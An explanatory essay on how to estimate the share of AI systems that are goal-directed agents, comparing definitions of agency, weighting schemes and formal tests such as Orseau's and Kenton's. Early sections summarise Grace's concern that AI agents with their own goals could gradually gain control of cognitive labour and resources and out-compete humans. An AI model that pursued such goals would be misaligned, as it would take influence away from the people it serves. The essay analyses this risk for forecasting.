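# Estimating the Share of AI Systems That Are Agents

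## What is being estimated

The agent share of AI is the fraction of AI systems that are agents, or of AI work that agents do. An agent is, roughly, something that acts to reach goals, whereas a tool, such as a route planner, only helps someone else reach theirs. Forecasters want to know the share because it bears on who or what will direct the work AI does in future. It is hard to estimate because it depends heavily on how "agent" is defined and what is counted.

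Katja Grace asked "How likely is an AI system to be an agent?" in *Will AI end everything?*, a talk at the 2023 EA Global conference. Grace works at AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop and affect the world, and she was trying to estimate the probability that AI would ruin the long-term future.

Grace treats useful thinking as a resource, which she calls cognitive labour. People use it for everything from walking round a coffee table to running a company. Nearly all of it has so far come from human brains, but Grace expects AI eventually to add far more than humans supply. In the talk she asked who would have this extra labour, rather than how much there would be. By agents she meant whatever controls where cognitive labour goes. People will still decide what the new thinking is for if AI arrives mostly as tools, but if much of it arrives as agents with values of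 their own, some of the thinking will go to whatever those agents want. In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, Grace (2026) describes the worry that humans who live among more capable agents with different goals will find it harder to get resources and influence, and to use them for human ends. This doesn't require a sudden takeover, since the agents could out-earn and out-argue people by ordinary means.

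The agent question was one of three that Grace used together as "a rough proxy" for the labour that AI agents will control. In the other two, she asked how much of its own thinking an AI system controls, and how much of the thinking done by non-agents will come under the control of AI systems. These matter because an agent may spend nearly all its time on its owner's errands, leaving little labour for its own ends, or it may direct a large set of tools and so control much more labour than its own. The agent share (Grace's guess was 28%) is therefore one input to her forecast, and a high share would not by itself mean that AI systems were in charge.

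Three years later, Grace (2026), in *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*, kept the talk's framing of a large supply of new cognitive labour and many new agents, whom she calls "guys". She is more explicit in the essay about what tools lack. They probably have no agenda of their own, do not understand the world richly enough to act in it, and cannot act independently. She gives no fraction and no longer asks how likely a given system is to be an agent. She assumes people will make a great many agents and thinks those agents will probably control most of the new labour. This shifts the emphasis from the odds that a single system is an agent to who ends up controlling the labour. Dogs are agents of a kind, she writes, but they command so little cognitive labour that they hardly change the situation for humans. A headcount that gave a dog the same weight as a person would therefore not measure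 what concerns her.

### Models, systems and scaffolds

A model is the trained network itself, a program whose many adjustable values (its weights) determine how it turns an input into an output. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Claude, Anthropic's family of models, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then refine it.

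Much of the refining uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs the developers want and penalises it for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence backed by some thirty governments, describes two common versions. The reward can reflect the preferences of human raters, or it can depend on something a machine can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. This matters to the question of whether a system is an agent because reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour based on its results, whatever inner process produced it, and developers may not know what that process is.

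An AI system, which is what people use, consists of a model and its software, tools, permissions and instructions. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as one of a system, because ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, web access and other applications.

The scaffold, or harness, is the software that lets a model do more than write text. *SIA* (2026), a paper on AI that improves itself, divides a task-solving program into a language model, a fixed opening text that frames the task, code that reads the model's tool calls, code that extracts the final answer, and a grader. The scaffold is the part that stays fixed while the model's output varies. The model cannot open a file itself, so it writes a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that requests the file. The scaffold recognises the request and routes it to a handler. Depending on the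 request, the handler opens a file, runs code or looks something up. The result goes back to the model as new input, and the model writes again.

The same model, with identical weights, can therefore run both in a chat window where it can only talk and in a product where it can delete files on a company's server. These two systems have very different action spaces, meaning the sets of things they are able to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda drawn up with more than 100 conference participants, recommends that evaluators record the system's version and environment because results may depend substantially on the configuration.

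It therefore makes sense to count systems, not bare models. Published lists sometimes mix the two. In a table of types of AI, Bengio and colleagues list Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model, as a language system, and Claude Code, a product that runs on Claude models, as an AI agent. A fraction calculated from such a table would divide products by a mixture of products and models.

### Two senses of "agent"

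Grace is asking about goal-directed agents, systems whose behaviour makes most sense as the pursuit of goals. AI Impacts' *Will advanced AI be agentic?*, a short wiki page that Grace last edited in 2024, uses the word in the same way: it goes straight from the question in its title to reasons for expecting some superhuman systems to be goal-directed. ("Some" is a good deal weaker than "most", and the page offers no fraction.)

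In the software industry, "agent" usually means a tool-using agent, a product that carries out a delegated task over several steps by calling tools. The glossary by Bengio and colleagues similarly describes an AI system that can adaptively perform complex tasks, use tools and interact with its environment to pursue goals, with little or no human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds planning to a similar definition and warns that different authors use non-equivalent definitions. *Agentic AI* (2026), from the French data-protection regulator CNIL, also finds no universally accepted definition.

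The two senses are easy to confuse because both kinds of definition mention goals. In industry definitions, though, the goal is often just the user's request. Bengio and colleagues note that users often specify an agent's goals in ordinary language. A system can work through such a request without having a goal in the sense Grace's argument requires.

Claude Code, a coding assistant, is clearly an agent in the industry's sense of the word, and Bengio and colleagues list it as one. When a programmer tells it that a test is failing and asks for a fix, the model writes calls to read the test and the function that the test checks, edit the code, and run the tests. If the tests still fail, it tries a different edit and runs them again, and it reports back once they pass.

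It is much less clear whether the system is a goal-directed agent. It found a way round an obstacle, and the hypothesis that it was trying to get the tests to pass would have predicted the second edit rather well. But the goal came from the programmer's message and may not outlast the session. A model trained on a vast number of records of programmers fixing bugs might also produce the same steps by continuing a familiar pattern. To decide between these explanations, one would have to do more than watch a single session. One would have to change the circumstances, for instance by blocking the usual route, and see whether the behaviour still tends towards the same result.

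Grace's criterion, control over how thinking is spent, does not settle the case either. The assistant looks like a tool because the programmer chose what the thinking was for, but a little like an employee because it chose how to spend that thinking at each step. Grace finds that tools lack independence, a grasp of their surroundings and an agenda. The assistant has a fair amount of independence and some grasp of its surroundings, so the doubt is mostly about whether it has an agenda.

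Her 2026 essay moves from one sense of "agent" to the other when it cites people scrambling to turn AI into "AI agents" as a sign that new agents are on the way. That may well be right as a forecast, but it cannot serve as a measurement. Counting products sold as agents gives the number of tool-using agents, and somebody would still have to find out how many of those are goal-directed.

### The share as a weighted average

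The same arithmetic serves for both senses. Number the systems 1, 2, 3 and so on. For system i, let aᵢ record whether it is an agent: 1 for yes, 0 for no, or a value in between if agency comes in degrees. Let wᵢ be the system's weight, the amount of whatever one is counting that belongs to it. The agent share F is

F = Σ(wᵢ × aᵢ) / Σwᵢ

With yes-or-no values this is the weight of the agents divided by the weight of everything.

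The choice of weights can change the share greatly. Suppose 5 of 100 systems are agents, and each agent does 50 times as much work as each of the other systems. If every system has a weight of 1, the agents' share is 5%. If systems are weighted by work, the 5 agents count for 50 units each and the other 95 systems for 1 unit each, so the agents' share is 250/345, or about 72%.

Grace's wording, which she calls a rough proxy, has this problem. The chance that a system picked at random is an agent equals the share by count. It equals the share of labour only if agents do as much work, on average, as AI systems in general. Otherwise, the share by count has to be multiplied by the ratio of the agents' average work to the average for all systems. In the example, that ratio is 50 to 3.45, or about 14.5, which raises 5% to 72%. If each agent did a fifth of the work of an ordinary system, the same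 five agents would do about 1% of the labour.

Mistakes about aᵢ also matter more for some systems than for others. Reclassifying one of the five agents as a tool lowers agents' share of the work from 72% to 58%, while reclassifying one of the 95 small systems as an agent raises it by only 0.3 percentage points. For estimating the share of work, carefully classifying the few most heavily used systems is therefore probably more useful than surveying thousands of obscure ones. The result also depends on degrees of agency. If the five agents score 0.5 each and everything else scores 0, agents' share of the work is 36%.

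Labour is the hardest weight to observe. Users are easier to count, but counting them gives a person who opens a chat window once a week the same weight as one whose coding assistant runs all night. Token counts come closer to measuring the amount of thinking done, and companies that run models can log them, but they are a poor measure of how useful that thinking was. Bengio and colleagues point out that reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, sometimes produce irrelevant or repetitive ones. The tokens in those steps count like any others. To convert tokens into labour, someone has to judge what the output was worth, for example by estimating how long a person would have taken to produce it. Some forecasts then express the total in digital workers, each one an amount of AI output equal to one person's work.

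No single kind of evidence supplies both aᵢ and wᵢ for the world's AI systems. Definitions provide the rule for assigning aᵢ. Formal measures of goal-directedness aim to make aᵢ computable, and laboratory tests check particular models for goal-directed behaviour under conditions the experimenters chose. Arguments from training and economic incentives mostly concern systems nobody has built yet, so they bear on how aᵢ might change and whether weight will shift from tools to agents.

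Registries and surveys identify systems, or the organisations that use them. They usually adopt the industry's sense of "agent" and weight each entry equally. Usage records add weights, in sessions or tokens, but only for the customers of the company that released them. Multiplying those weights by a value of aᵢ from a laboratory test of goals is valid only if the test covered the same systems, set up in the same way. Forecasting models need values for both the weights and aᵢ, often chosen by judgement. Projections from computing capacity mainly estimate the denominator, which is the total amount of future AI labour, from agents and tools combined.

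## Definitions of an agent, and whether agency comes in degrees

The definition of an agent determines aᵢ, the value that records whether a system is an agent, and published definitions differ enough to put the agent share anywhere from 0% to 100%. Russell and Norvig's 1995 AI textbook gives one of the broadest definitions, under which anything counts as an agent if one can regard it as sensing its surroundings and doing something to them. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that every program then qualifies if taking input counts as sensing and giving output counts as acting. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems have no genuine agency because they operate within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. Neither view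 is much use to a forecaster, because under each one a spell checker and a coding agent get the same aᵢ.

### The main definitions

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, surveyed the field during an earlier wave of enthusiasm, when one consultancy expected agent technology to be worth some $3.5 billion by 2000. They feared that "agent" might become a "noise" term, so they separated a weak sense from a strong one. In the weak sense, an agent is a computer system with four properties:

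- Autonomy: it operates without direct intervention by people or others, and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- Social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of agent-communication language.
- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds to changes there in good time.
- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals, as well as responding to events.

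The strong sense adds that people build or describe the system using concepts they normally apply only to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. This condition depends partly on how people describe the system, and it excludes very little. Wooldridge and Jennings repeat the computer scientist Shoham's example of a light switch, which one can coherently treat as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes people want it to. This description is consistent with everything the switch does, but it adds nothing to the simpler mechanical explanation. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore suggest that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description needs beliefs and desires, an approach they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

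Franklin and Graesser wanted to separate agents from ordinary programs. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", so that its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program fails this test because its output would not normally change its next input, and because it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. A thermostat passes, which they accepted as a risk of having a definition at all. Goals that a designer built in count as the agent's "own agenda", so Grace must mean something stronger when she writes that tools probably have no agenda of their own.

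Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, chose not to draw a line. They list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, particularly in combination:

- Underspecification: how far the system can accomplish a goal that operators or designers give it without their spelling out how.
- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no human mediating or intervening.
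- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far its designers or its training equip it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, in order to reach a goal, or to make predictions over a long horizon.

Their example is a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes up the notes. A more agentic system needs only the topic and looks through the related work itself. WebGPT, an early language model that could browse the web, could do this to some extent.

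*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science and draws out four properties, each with its own scale from 0 to 5. The autonomy scale, adapted from one for self-driving cars, measures how much the system depends on its principal, the person or group it acts for. At A.0 the system can act only as the principal dictates. At A.1 it can carry out a single automated task, and everything else happens under direct oversight. At A.2 it can carry out a range of tasks, but the principal has to stay engaged and be ready to take over. At A.3 it does most tasks independently and relies on the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything independently in certain circumstances and is overseen by the principal in others. At A.5 it is fully autonomous, with no oversight or control.

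Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. A simulated environment counts least, an environment the system reaches only through people counts more, and the physical world counts most. Goal complexity runs from no goal to an unbounded ability to generate new goals. Generality runs from no ability in any domain to the whole range of human cognitive tasks.

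Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* describes agency along five dimensions. Four of them (goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy and planning) resemble those above, although Dung's requirements for the upper end are stricter. For example, a system with high-level goal-directedness must represent how valuable different outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and use both to choose what to do. A system that has only learned which actions tend to have good results acts from habit and does not meet this requirement.

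The fifth dimension is intentionality, the ability to act for reasons. A system has it if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, then endorse or revise them. Dung's examples are humans and perhaps intelligent animals. Minimal agency requires much less. A system qualifies if it seeks out certain states in many different situations and maintains them when something disturbs them, and even bacteria do this.

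### Six hard cases

The table applies four of the definitions to six systems: a thermostat, a route planner that shows a driver the quickest way, a chess engine, a chatbot that can search the web, a script that backs up files every night, and a coding agent that edits a program until its tests pass. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's column uses only their minimum conditions, which are that an agent must pursue a goal and be able to interact with and influence an environment. Dung's column uses minimal goal-directedness.

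| System | Wooldridge and Jennings, weak sense | Franklin and Graesser | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, minimum | Dung, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| Route planner | No | Only if it replans on the way | Yes | Arguable |
| Chess engine | Doubtful | Yes, during a game | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot with web search | Partly | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Scheduled script | No | No | Arguable | No |
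| Coding agent | Yes, once started | Yes, during a session | Yes | Yes |

Franklin and Graesser classified the thermostat themselves, and Dung classified the chess engine. Most of the other entries apply the published wording to systems not discussed in the original papers, and a reader could reasonably change several of them. Even so, the share of systems that clearly pass ranges from one in six under the weak sense to five in six under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's minimum.

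The thermostat is not an agent in the weak sense because it neither communicates nor takes initiative. *Intelligent Agents*, a later textbook chapter by Wooldridge, handles such cases by distinguishing agents from *intelligent* agents. It defines an agent as a computer system capable of autonomous action in some environment to meet its design objectives, which includes a thermostat. An intelligent agent must also be reactive, pro-active and socially able, so a thermostat does not qualify.

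Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, exclude the thermostat altogether. They require an agent to generate actions towards an objective, represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. If someone rewired a heating system so that the "on" signal cooled the room, the thermostat would keep sending that signal as the room got colder.

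Franklin and Graesser asked what would happen if a payroll program called itself on a certain day of the month, a case close to the scheduled script, but they left the question open. A timer removes the need for a person to start the program, which is a kind of autonomy, but it does not make the program more responsive to results. In Wooldridge's account, an ordinary procedure has a goal in the sense that its author intends some effect, but it can keep executing after its assumptions have stopped being true. A backup script, for example, may keep trying to write to a full disk. By contrast, Wooldridge's examples of agents include a small program that continually monitors a user's mailbox and changes an icon when mail arrives.

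Whether the route planner counts as an agent depends largely on how it runs. A planner that prints directions on request resembles the pocket calculator, which Dung excludes because there is no state that it continuously seeks or maintains. A planner that detects a missed turn and finds a new route to the same destination does have such a state. Franklin and Graesser made the same distinction for spell checkers. One that a writer runs after finishing a document is typically not an agent, while one that monitors typing and corrects errors as they occur might well be. *Agency from a causal perspective*, an essay that lists eight dimensions of agency, classes GPS navigation as somewhat goal-directed but without any drive to preserve itself.

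Web search makes the chatbot harder to classify. Dung notes that ChatGPT starts acting only when someone prompts it, and that a language model without additions produces only text, so it cannot intervene in the world by itself. With search, the chatbot's query determines what it reads next, which creates a short loop of acting and sensing. But the loop usually ends with the answer, and search improves the chatbot's ability to observe the world more than its ability to change it. The chatbot meets Dung's minimum for a different reason. The best way to predict a sufficiently complex language model is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately. That goal is not the user's, and it would not obviously lead a system to compete with people for resources.

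### The case for degrees

These verdicts often depend on small changes to a product, such as whether it replans or can run a search, and it seems odd that such a change should turn something from a non-agent into an agent. Grace avoided this in her 2023 talk by treating agency as a spectrum. Rocks are near the bottom. At the top is an ideal agent that sees the whole distribution of futures each action could lead to, evaluates them perfectly, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. For an action x,

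EU(x) = Σ P(o | x) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | x) is the probability of an outcome if the agent does x, and U(o) is how much the agent values that outcome. Suppose one action gives an even chance of outcomes worth 10 and 0, and another guarantees an outcome worth 4. The ideal agent takes the gamble, because its expected utility is 5.

Grace thinks the agentic extreme of the spectrum is infeasible, so probably nothing reaches it. She puts humans somewhere in the middle, since they seem to have goals to some extent but are not very consistent about them. She says she would start to worry about an AI system roughly as agentic as a human. She also says a spectrum is probably "far too simple".

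She is probably right to doubt it. The ideal at the top of her spectrum is mostly consistency, meaning how closely a system's choices match the pursuit of one set of values. A good chess engine is likely to be closer to that ideal than any person when playing chess. But a person can take up new goals, act outside the game and keep a project going for decades. A single spectrum can't properly place a system that is far ahead of people in one respect and far behind in the others.

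Dung argues for describing agency along several dimensions because this is more informative. A binary label of "agent" or "not an agent" cannot describe how a chess engine differs from a cat if both qualify, or from a rock if neither does. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, likewise suggests that it might be best to stop looking for a canonical definition and describe agents by dimensions that may be more or less developed. This is an improvement for research that compares animals and machines. However, the agent share is a single number, so estimating it requires reducing the dimensions to one value of aᵢ for each system.

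### Several dimensions, one score

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel keep their four scales separate and profile each system on them. Their examples include AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Waymo's self-driving car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
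| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Under Dung's cautious rule for comparing profiles, one system is more agentic overall than another if it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on some. Claude with tools therefore ranks above both ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and the Waymo car ranks above AlphaGo. The other three pairs can't be ranked this way. For instance, the car has more autonomy than Claude but less generality.

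Ranking those pairs requires weights, and there is no obvious basis for choosing them. A plain average gives the car 3.5 and Claude 3.25. If generality counts double, both score 3.2. If it counts triple, Claude leads 3.17 to 3.0. Even the plain average assumes that all steps are equal in size, but nothing in the scales shows that the step from A.3 to A.4 is as large as the step from A.1 to A.2, let alone as large as a step in generality.

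Averaging also lets a high score on one dimension make up for a zero on another. Dung describes a robot that selects its movements at random. It needs no outside help to move or affect the world, so it could score well on autonomy and efficacy even though it isn't pursuing anything. Multiplying the scores would solve this, because one zero makes the product zero. But then a system that worked entirely through human intermediaries could get zero for directness, and so zero overall, however well it planned.

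Efficacy also causes a problem specific to the agent share. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that building agents into services with hundreds of millions of users dramatically raises their efficacy. The weight wᵢ in the formula for the share may already include the amount of use, so if use also raises aᵢ, a popular system's users are counted twice. The efficacy scale was made for judging risk, and it gives some strange results as a measure of agency. A thermostat, which has a minor impact on a physical environment, would get E.3, the same level as Claude with tools.

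### The case for keeping a threshold

If 100 equally weighted systems each score 0.1 for agency, the agent share is 10%. It is also 10% if ten of them score 1 and the other ninety score 0. These cases are very different for Grace's question, because the second contains ten new parties with goals of their own and the first may contain none. Averaging degrees of agency hides this difference, which is a good reason to decide first what qualifies as an agent.

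People who think agency comes in degrees still tend to keep a cut-off. Dung makes minimal goal-directedness a condition for everything else, and Miehling and colleagues place systems on a spectrum but rule out devices that cannot adapt. Chan and colleagues introduce agency as a matter of degree, then say that factory robots "are autonomous but do not have agency", because they stay within the factory and affect only the product they are making.

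Some philosophers would set a much stricter standard for agency. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* argues that AI research should use "agent" more narrowly, closer to its meaning in the philosophy of action, where an agent is a system that things can be "up to". In the symposium report *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, Facal (2026) describes a tension between the two fields, since AI researchers often call something an agent without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility. The stricter standard has some appeal for forecasting who will direct future work, because if it is never up to a system what it works on, its owner will presumably decide.

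The objection to thresholds is that any particular one is somewhat arbitrary. Franklin and Graesser say that only mathematical concepts have sharp boundaries, and they expected their own definition to fail in borderline cases. If many systems are close to the threshold, a minor software update could move a large part of the total across it.

The most workable approach is probably to set an explicit minimum, give systems below it a score of 0, and score those above it by how strongly they show the relevant properties. The minimum should depend on the question. To estimate the share of tool-using agents, it may be enough that a system carries out several steps with tools. For Grace's purposes, the minimum should be well above Dung's, because bacteria meet Dung's and nobody expects them to take control of much cognitive labour.

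### A scoring example

This table uses Chan and colleagues' four characteristics to show how much the counting rule matters. The scores are illustrative guesses, where 0 means little or none of a characteristic, 0.5 means some and 1 means a lot.

| System | Under-specification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
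| Route planner | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chess engine | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Chatbot with web search | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scheduled script | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Coding agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The thermostat, the route planner and the chatbot all score 0.5, although they have little in common. The thermostat acts directly but follows a fixed rule. The chatbot works out for itself how to answer an open question, but a person has to carry out any action that follows from the answer.

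Suppose each system counts as one unit and has a characteristic if it scores at least 0.5. Under an "all four" rule, only the coding agent is an agent, so the agent share is 1/6, or 17%. Under an "any two" rule, every system except the script is an agent, and the share is 83%. Using the average scores as degrees of agency gives 3.5/6, or 58%.

Stricter scoring also changes these results. If a system must score a full 1 to count as having a characteristic, the route planner and the chatbot no longer pass "any two", and that share falls from 83% to 50%. If a programmer must also approve every change the coding agent makes, its directness might drop to 0.5, and the share passing "all four" would then be zero.

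The share also depends on which systems count as AI. Many people would not call a thermostat or a backup script AI. Excluding both leaves four systems, and with the 0.5 cut-off, the share is then 25% under "all four", 100% under "any two" and 69% by averages. The four systems' scores are the same as before, so the change comes entirely from the exclusions.

If systems were weighted by the work they do, the classification of thermostats would barely affect the agent share, because they do hardly any cognitive labour, but the classification of chatbots could still change it a lot. Suppose chatbots did 60% of all AI work and coding agents did the other 40%. The agent share would be 40% under "all four", 100% under "any two" and 70% by averages, depending only on how the chatbots were classified.

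### Agency divided among components

All of these rules can be applied only after someone has decided what counts as one system. That can be hard to decide when the goal, the planning and the action are in different places. A driver using a route planner chooses the destination and steers, while the planner works out the route. A self-driving taxi plans the route and drives, but the passenger chooses the destination. A delivery company might have one program decide which parcels to send first, a second plan the routes, and a third drive the vans. None of these programs does all three jobs, but together they might meet most of the definitions above.

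Under Franklin and Graesser's definition, an agent can be made of parts that are also agents. Their example is Sumpy, a program that maintained a computer's file system. One part of Sumpy moved through the directories, one compressed files, one made backups, and one put the program to sleep when the computer was busy. Each part sensed and acted for itself and ran continuously, so each met the definition, as did Sumpy as a whole. If a machine ran Sumpy and five programs that were not agents, the agent share would be one in six (17%) with Sumpy counted as a single system, and four in nine (44%) with its parts counted separately.

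Weighting by work removes that discrepancy, because Sumpy does the same amount of work however one divides it. But weighting does not help when the whole is an agent and the parts are not. Miehling and colleagues argue that a kind of collective agency can emerge when tool-using language models interact with one another, with people and with their environment. They count each of those models as an agent, though a much simpler one than the whole, but a stricter definition might count only the whole. For example, a coding product might use one model to write a plan, another to carry out each instruction without seeing the rest, and a fixed script to run the tests. Someone who assessed the components separately might find no agents, while someone who assessed the whole product would find one and count all its work as done by agents.

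Components may also come together only briefly. Franklin and Graesser consider a group of scheduling agents that arrange a meeting for their users and then disperse, and do not count the group as an agent because it does not persist. Anyone who counts groups of components as agents therefore has to say how long a group must last. A product that sets up a new team of models for every task could add thousands of agents to a yearly total but only a handful to a count taken at a single moment.

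A person may also be one of the components. If a programmer chooses the goal and approves each step, the unit that pursues the goal is the programmer and the software together. This makes little difference to a count of tool-using agents, since the product is still an agent in the industry's sense, but it matters a great deal for Grace's question of who controls where the labour goes. If software does 95% of a team's thinking but a human decides what the thinking is for, humans may not have lost any control. For Grace's question, the sensible unit is the smallest assembly that contains the goal, the planning and the means of acting. The count would also record whether the goal comes from a person and whether that person can still change it.

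## Formal measures of goal-directedness

A definition can require that an agent pursue a goal, but someone still has to decide whether a given system does. Several groups of researchers have tried to replace that judgement with a calculation. Most start from Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what a thing will do by assuming that it has certain beliefs and desires and will act rationally on them. The main alternative is the physical stance, which means predicting what it will do from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. In Dennett's view, people are justified in attributing goals to something when this helps them predict its behaviour.

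In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three of Dennett's examples. Newtonian physics explains why a falling stone follows a parabola, while supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "start heating if the room is too cold" and the goal-based description "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The intentional stance works much better for a Go-playing computer such as AlphaGo. A mechanical description of the network that picks its moves would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but saying that the computer is trying to win at Go takes only a few words.

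### Goals against mechanisms

Orseau and colleagues turned this into a contest between two kinds of explanation. A device explanation is a rule that maps the system's inputs directly to its outputs. An agent explanation names a goal and predicts whatever outputs would best achieve it, with some allowance for mistakes. Nobody knows in advance which rule or which goal is right, so each side is a weighted average over many candidates:

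M(device) = Σ w_d × P(outputs | inputs, rule d)

M(agent) = Σ w_u × P(outputs | inputs, goal u)

The weights on each side add up to 1. If the system was equally likely beforehand to be an agent or a device, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device))

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each of the four candidate goals was to reach a different balloon. A device could respond only to its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it, which still allows more than a hundred trillion fixed rules. The experimenters chose the triangle's path themselves, then calculated which explanation fitted it better. In the table, misfit is the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability under each explanation, so a lower number is a better fit.

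| Path | Device misfit | Agent misfit | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Almost 0 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 99.9% |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Almost 100% |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 8% |

The inefficient path still counts as an agent's because that balloon was hard to reach, and reaching it by any path was good evidence of a goal.

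On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, then changed course and went to a different one. The device misfit was 64.5. If an agent had to keep the same goal throughout, the agent misfit was 92.1, so the triangle was clearly classified as a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent misfit fell to 30.3, and the triangle was clearly classified as an agent. The classification therefore depends heavily on which kinds of agent the observer considers.

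The assumption of even odds is also a problem for anyone estimating the agent share, because the prior probability that a system is an agent is roughly what they are trying to find out. The choice of prior hardly matters when the evidence is strong. With a prior of 10% instead of 50%, the triangle that went straight to the balloon still has a 99% chance of being an agent. But the randomly moving triangle has about a 1% chance with a prior of 10%, and a 43% chance with a prior of 90%. An average over many cases with weak evidence would largely reflect the assumed prior.

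The choice of device explanations raises a deeper difficulty. Orseau and colleagues consider including every possible computer program and giving shorter programs more weight. One of those programs can work out what an agent with a given goal would do. The device description of an agent is then longer than the agent description by at most the fixed length of that extra code, however long one watches. They suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run, which restores much of the difference between the two descriptions. Whether a system counts as an agent then depends partly on the observer, who uses goals because the full mechanical calculation would take too long.

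### Changing the world and watching for a response

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would have followed a different policy, or rule for choosing its actions, if those actions had affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would probably change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper objects to testing only how well a system's behaviour fits a goal, because such a test considers only what the system actually does and might classify a rock that happens to block a pipe as an agent whose goal is to stop the water. The proposed definition excludes the rock because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

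The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of reaching the side it chose and a 0.25 probability of slipping to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of finding the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it goes left, so a mouse that wants cheese should go right.

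Suppose an experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. A mouse that wants cheese should start going left. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side 75% of the time. A mouse that keeps going right in both cases was probably not going right to get the cheese.

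To make this a general procedure, Kenton and colleagues draw a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Here the mouse's choice affects its position, which affects whether it gets the cheese. Each variable also has a mechanism, which sets how it depends on its causes. The mechanisms in the example are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the odds for the cheese. The procedure then has four steps:

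1. Change one mechanism while holding the others fixed, and see whether the mouse's decision rule responds. It responds to both the ice and the cheese odds.
2. Cut a variable off from everything it affects, and repeat the test. If position no longer has any bearing on the cheese, the mouse stops responding to the ice, so position mattered only as a means. The cheese has no further effects in the graph to cut, and the mouse responds to it anyway.
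3. Cut the mouse's choice off from its effects. The mouse should now stop responding to the cheese odds, because nothing it does makes any difference.
4. Label a variable as a decision if its mechanism responds in this way, and label what it responds to for its own sake as a utility.

The procedure provably recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. One is that every agent always chooses the best policy for its utility, and another is that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way. Few real systems would satisfy both.

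Like Miehling and colleagues' definition, this test excludes the thermostat, which would not adapt to a rewired heating system. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The finished policy no longer changes, so it is generally not an agent, but the training process that produced it is.

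One training run may produce a model that runs in millions of separate sessions, and it is unclear whether a count of AI systems should treat that as one agent, millions or none. A language model's weights are fixed after training, but a coding agent reads the results of its own tool calls and may change its approach within a session. If the usual test command started deleting files, and the agent noticed and stopped using it, the deployed system would have adapted to that change without retraining, though it might not adapt to a subtler one.

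### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

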